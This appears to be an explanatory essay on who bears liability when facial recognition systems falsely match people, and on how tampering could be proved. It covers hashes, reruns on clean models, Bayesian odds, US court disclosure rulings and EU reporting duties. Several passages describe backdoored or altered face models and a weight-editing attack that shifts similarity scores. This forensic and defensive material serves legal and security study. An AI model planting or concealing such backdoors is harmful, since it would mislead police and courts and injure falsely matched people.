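Responsibility should depend on whether anybody could have caught the error after the software made it. An unattended door opens at once, so the integrator should bear most of Dina's loss. An arrest gives officers time to look for other evidence, so the police should bear most of Carl's, but they should be able to recover part of it from the integrator if the model was altered. Evan's employer could have compared two photographs before calling him an impostor, but neither American nor European law reliably makes it pay for failing to do so.

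### Results for the three victims

The table assumes that the victims can prove what happened to the model.

| Claim against | Carl, arrested | Dina, injured | Evan, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Strong in law, but often uncollectable | The same, and she can also sue the burglar | Strong in law, but often uncollectable |
| Developer of the clean original | Very weak | Very weak | Very weak |
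| Integrator, US law | Uncertain: lost liberty fits poorly into negligence and product law | Good | Weak, unless the fault disadvantages a protected group or the check counts as a credit report |
| Integrator, new EU product rules | Only for a recognised psychological injury | Good | None |
| Deployer, US law | Good if police relied on the match alone, otherwise weak | Weak, unless the landlord ignored warnings | Weak, unless the fault disadvantages a protected group |
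| Deployer, EU data protection law | Possible | Possible | Possible, particularly if no person reviewed the rejection |

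## Showing that a false match was an attack

A person harmed by a false match usually cannot tell whether an ordinary error or an attack caused it. Dina, the tenant in the worked example, knows only that her front door opened to a burglar. If an unaltered model wrongly matched the burglar's face to hers, she would struggle to show a manufacturing defect, because the terminal worked as its maker intended. Her claim against the integrator is much stronger if somebody altered the model before the sale. The landlord, the integrator or an online service holds the evidence she needs.

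Carl, who was arrested by police, can sue the officers without this evidence, but he would need it to recover anything from the integrator. The integrator also has a reason to keep good records, because proof that somebody changed the model after the sale would help its defence.

### Records that could reveal tampering

| Record | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original image and every edited copy | Whether somebody edited the face or wore a suspicious pattern | Says little about the model until an expert reruns it |
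| Full candidate list with scores | Whether the victim stood out, and whether unlike faces scored highly | Lookalikes also score highly |
| Threshold and past changes to it | Whether an insider lowered it | Many police searches have no threshold |
| Model version and hash | Whether the system was running the approved file | No help if the approved file was already altered |
| History of the stored photograph | Who added or replaced it, and when | May not reveal a morph submitted at enrolment |

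A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single weight in a model produces a different hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody has found a practical way to alter a file and keep the same hash. A version number is much weaker evidence because an attacker can change the weights without changing the number.

The system has to calculate the hash from the model file it is actually running and store it where someone who can replace the model cannot edit it. The hash also has to be compared with one from a trustworthy source. In the worked example, the integrator approved an altered copy, so every customer's terminal would show the hash the integrator expected. Only a comparison with the hash of the developer's original would reveal the change. Face detectors and spoof detectors need hashes too, because an attacker can plant a backdoor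 in either.

These records can be deleted before anyone asks for them. The EU's AI Act will require systems that identify people remotely to log when each search took place, which gallery it used, the image behind each match and who checked the result, but not a model hash. The logs must be kept for at least six months. In Florida, more than eight months passed between the email that named Robert Dillon as a match and his arrest. Under a six-month rule, the police could have deleted the log before he knew he needed it.

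### Rerunning the picture on a clean model

An expert with the right files can start by repeating the comparison on the preserved model. The score should be nearly identical to the original. If it is not, somebody has changed the pictures, the software or its settings, though perhaps for an innocent reason.

The expert then runs the same two pictures through a model known to be clean, ideally the developer's original of the same version. If the suspect copy gives Carl and the robber a similarity of 0.8 and the original gives them 0.1, the difference between the files explains the match. Repeating the test with other photographs of both men would help show whether the suspect copy consistently confuses them, as it should if a backdoor makes it treat them as the same person.

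The expert often can't get a clean original of the model, because the developer keeps its models secret or the suspect copy is the only one left. The expert then has to compare it with another developer's model, but untampered models also disagree. They were trained on different photographs and represent faces somewhat differently, so one may score a stranger just above its match threshold and another just below.

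Police search results vary for many other reasons, so the following discrepancies are not good evidence of tampering. In the robbery case against Francisco Arteaga, a New Jersey intelligence centre found no match, but the New York police found him after making their own still from the same footage and searching a different gallery. In a New Jersey murder case, one search ranked Tybear Miles eighth out of ten candidates, while another returned five pictures of him as its top five results. Immigration agents in Oregon scanned one woman twice and got two different wrong names.

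A clean model also cannot detect a swapped photograph, because it will correctly match the intruder to the picture on file. Only the photograph's history would show that it had been swapped.

### How likely is an attack after a failed rerun?

Bayes' theorem applies here, as it did to the effect of a line-up on the odds of guilt. If the models are, say, ten times as likely to disagree after an attack as after an ordinary error, a disagreement multiplies the odds that the false match was an attack by ten.

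Suppose one false match in 10,000 comes from an attack, and the clean model is 20 times as likely to give a different result after an attack as after an ordinary error. A different result then raises the probability that the false match was an attack from 0.01% to about 0.2%.

Of a million false matches, 100 might come from attacks. If the clean model disagrees in 80% of the attacks and 4% of the ordinary errors, it flags 80 attacks and 39,996 errors, so only about one flagged case in 500 is an attack.

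Both inputs are invented. The National Academies found no comprehensive data on police searches, so nobody could calculate what share of false matches come from attacks. The ratio of 20 is probably too high, since it requires sound models to disagree on at most 5% of ordinary errors. If they disagree on half, the ratio cannot exceed 2, and the probability of an attack is at most about 0.02%.

A civil claimant generally has to show that something is more likely than not, which in this example would take a ratio of about 10,000. A wrong hash could supply much of that ratio. Suppose the hash is wrong in 99% of attacks but in only one in 1,000 ordinary errors, because a technician installed an update without recording it. That gives a ratio of 990, and multiplying it by the earlier ratio of 20 raises the probability of an attack to about 66%. This figure is too high, because an unrecorded update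 could cause both the wrong hash and the disagreement, so the two are not independent.

Evidence about people can matter as much as evidence about files. If a dismissed engineer had threatened the victim and still had access to the model, the starting probability of an attack might be one in 100 instead of one in 10,000. The disagreement alone would then raise it to about 17%.

A criminal defendant needs only reasonable doubt about the identification, not proof of an attack, and an ordinary error creates that doubt just as well. Most court rulings on access to these records have therefore come from criminal cases about reliability rather than tampering.

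### Arteaga and Miles

Arteaga's lawyer asked for thirteen items, including the software's name and version, its source code, its error rates, the edited pictures and the complete candidate list. Prosecutors handed over the match report and the first ten candidates with their scores. The trial judge refused the rest, partly because the software belonged to the New York police and was outside the prosecutors' control.

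In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court reversed that decision. A defence expert had explained that nobody could replicate the result without details of the model and its training data. The judges ordered the prosecutors to provide everything on the list.

Arteaga never got the details of the facial recognition search. Prosecutors said they could not supply them, largely because the search had taken place in another state, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children. Tamar Lerer of the state public defender's office said prosecutors in other cases were also failing to provide the information and telling defence lawyers to subpoena it themselves.

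Three years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court replaced the fixed list with a case-by-case test in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026). Police had searched with a picture from an Instagram account that an informant said belonged to a man called "Fat Daddy". The prosecution gave Miles four pages of results and a letter in which the state police said they had no record of the request, so it was unclear where the results had come from.

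The court unanimously ordered the prosecution to identify the software, its version, the database and the operator, and to hand over the original picture, any edited copies and the photographs that matched. It said a fair trial would require such basic information in most cases. But it reversed the order to disclose the source code and other proprietary information, at least for now. If the prosecution shows good cause for secrecy, the defendant must demonstrate a "particularized need". The judge then considers whether an expert supports the request, how specific it is, and whether a protective order could keep the information confidential.

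A defendant who suspects tampering may be unable to meet this test, because the best evidence of a need to examine the model may be inside the model. Miles's lawyer told the court that he did not know whether the source code would help. The basic information partly addresses this problem, because an expert who has the pictures and the version number can rerun the comparison elsewhere and use a striking disagreement to justify asking for more.

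Full compliance with Arteaga's thirteen-item request would have helped him challenge the accuracy of the search, but it might not have revealed tampering, and it probably would not have revealed a backdoor. Source code describes how a neural network is built and run, but the weights determine which faces it confuses, so an altered model can run on exactly the same code as a clean one. Arteaga did not specifically ask for the weights, a hash, a log of model updates or the history of his stored photograph.

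### Rulings outside New Jersey

A Maryland appeals court reversed Craig Johnson's robbery conviction in August 2025 because prosecutors had disclosed the facial recognition search only about a week before his trial. The prosecutors said the search had returned one result, Johnson, and that they did not know which program the police had used. Berman's *Criminal Conviction Reversed After State Failed to Timely & Fully Disclose* quotes the court as calling the search "the fruit-bearing tree" from which all the other evidence came. The opinion is unreported, so it does not bind other courts.

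*Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case* (internetcases) reports that in June 2025 a New York court dismissed a case in which the government had used unauthorised face recognition and failed to pursue and disclose records held by the police and fire departments.

Other courts have been less willing to require disclosure. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026), a survey for the privacy group EPIC, cites a 2020 New York case in which the court limited disclosure to the matches themselves. In Florida, judges rejected Willie Lynch's complaint about undisclosed search results because he had not shown a reasonable probability that the results would have changed the verdict, which is hard to show without seeing them.

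Lesley also cites a Michigan case as an example of courts refusing to let defendants find out whether police used face recognition at all, on the grounds that such requests are "too speculative". According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *People of Michigan v. Quay Seth Clark* (2025), the defendant had admitted the shooting in a police interview, so the information was unlikely to help him.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for some civil claimants to prove their case. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. These rules could spare Dina from proving exactly how the model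 changed.

### Searches that police never mentioned

Defendants can request these records only if they know about the search. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on police records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states. Many of the people arrested never learned that software had connected them to a crime. Officers wrote that they had identified suspects "through investigative means", or credited a witness or another officer, according to an extract in Slashdot's *US Police Seldom Disclose Use of AI-Powered Facial Recognition, Investigation Finds*. Police in Coral Springs, Florida, told officers not to reveal the searches.

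Judges may also not know that a match came from facial recognition. In the Ohio case of Qeyeon Tolbert, a detective's warrant application said that police had "received an identification" from the "Fusion center". The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) explains that this was a Clearview AI search that had returned pictures of several people, which the application did not mention. Tolbert could challenge the warrant only because the prosecutor eventually told him about the search. If an attacker manipulated such a search, the police's silence would help the attacker, because nobody outside the investigation would know there was a match to examine.

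Even a disclosed search may be hard to trace. Biometric Update reports that Pinellas County, which runs the FACES search system, also has an updated version called FACESNXT. A file that lists only "FACES" may not show which software produced a match, let alone which model.

### Why police and vendors want secrecy

The New Jersey State Association of Chiefs of Police (2025) set out the police case in a brief in *Miles*, comparing face recognition to a confidential informant, whose identity prosecutors can usually keep secret. The chiefs argued that a search rarely justifies access to the software's inner workings if it only produces a lead and prosecutors do not use it at trial. Small police forces may lack both the staff and the right to produce a supplier's code, and suppliers might stop selling to the police if every defendant could demand it.

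The comparison with an informant is weak because a program cannot suffer retaliation. The argument about later evidence is stronger because Miles's sister and former girlfriend, who knew him far better than a stranger at a line-up would, recognised him in footage. But they placed him near the scene about ninety minutes before the shooting, and nobody identified him as the gunman, so the other candidates in the search could still matter to his defence. The chiefs accepted that defendants may ask how police used the software and whether it returned other matches.

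Vendors have a commercial reason for secrecy because a competitor with a copy of their model could avoid the cost of training one. Some require customers to sign non-disclosure agreements, New Jersey Monitor reports. After New York police used face recognition to find a man accused of stealing socks in 2019, prosecutors said giving him details would violate trade secret protections, according to Lesley. She wants legislators to follow Idaho, which bars trade secret objections when defendants ask about software used to assess their risk before trial.

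Secrecy also makes some attacks harder, because attackers do better when they know a model's design or can read its scores. A court can avoid publishing these details by letting an expert run the comparison on the vendor's premises, under an order not to reveal them. A hash can be disclosed without this risk, because nobody can reconstruct a model from it. Police forces could require suppliers by contract to record the model's hash for every search.

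Lerer welcomed the *Miles* ruling on trade secrets, even though it went against the defence for now. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling recognises that "commercial concerns must yield to constitutional rights". New Jersey still had no statewide rules on police face recognition, more than four years after its attorney general's office asked for public comments.

### Who has to report an attack

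Companies and public bodies may notice a pattern that no single victim could see. European law requires some of them to report it:

| EU law | What must be reported | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | Breaches of personal data, including unauthorised changes, unless they are unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | May 2018 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents affecting a product | First warning in 24 hours, more detail in 72 | 11 September 2026 |
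| AI Act | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems, including breaches of fundamental rights law | Usually 15 days | In practice 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules begin for biometric systems |

A swapped gallery photograph could fall under the data protection rule, and an altered door terminal under the Cyber Resilience Act. But the reporting deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of the problem, so a company that mistakes an attack for an ordinary false match won't know it has an attack to report. The AI Act partly avoids this because a serious incident counts whether or not anybody intended it.

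The United States has no general federal duty to report a false match, though voluntary registers record some of them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1353* (2026) lists the Oregon scans as "unintentional", but an automatic classifier assigned that label to an entry with a single news report, and nobody had examined the facial recognition software. The entry appeared about three months after the incident, by which time some systems might have deleted their logs.

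### Testing the system that is in use

An independent tester could look for tampering without waiting for a victim. They would run a fixed set of photographs through the system at installation, record the exact scores and repeat the test every week. Unlike an accuracy benchmark, this test does not need to include the people an attacker has targeted. An attack that deletes one direction from a 512-number embedding typically changes other people's similarity scores by about a thousandth, which is too little to affect accuracy but far more than the rounding differences expected when the same file runs twice.

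This follows from the algebra of the attack, not from a trial on a deployed system. The test would miss a model altered before installation, and it could miss a change in scores if the service rounds them to whole percentages. Legitimate updates would also change the scores, so the supplier would have to announce them. Customers of an online service could still run the test themselves, without access to the model.

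Outsiders who try something similar without permission take a legal risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and allows companies to sue. Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. A supplier's contract may also forbid probing or reverse engineering, and a researcher who collects strangers' faces for a test may break biometric privacy laws.

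Researchers have mostly avoided these problems by buying ordinary accounts, as they did with Amazon's Rekognition, or by testing devices they own. They cannot buy access to a police gallery or to an entry terminal in someone else's building. Police forces and building operators could give written permission for tests within agreed limits and promise not to sue researchers who privately report what they find.
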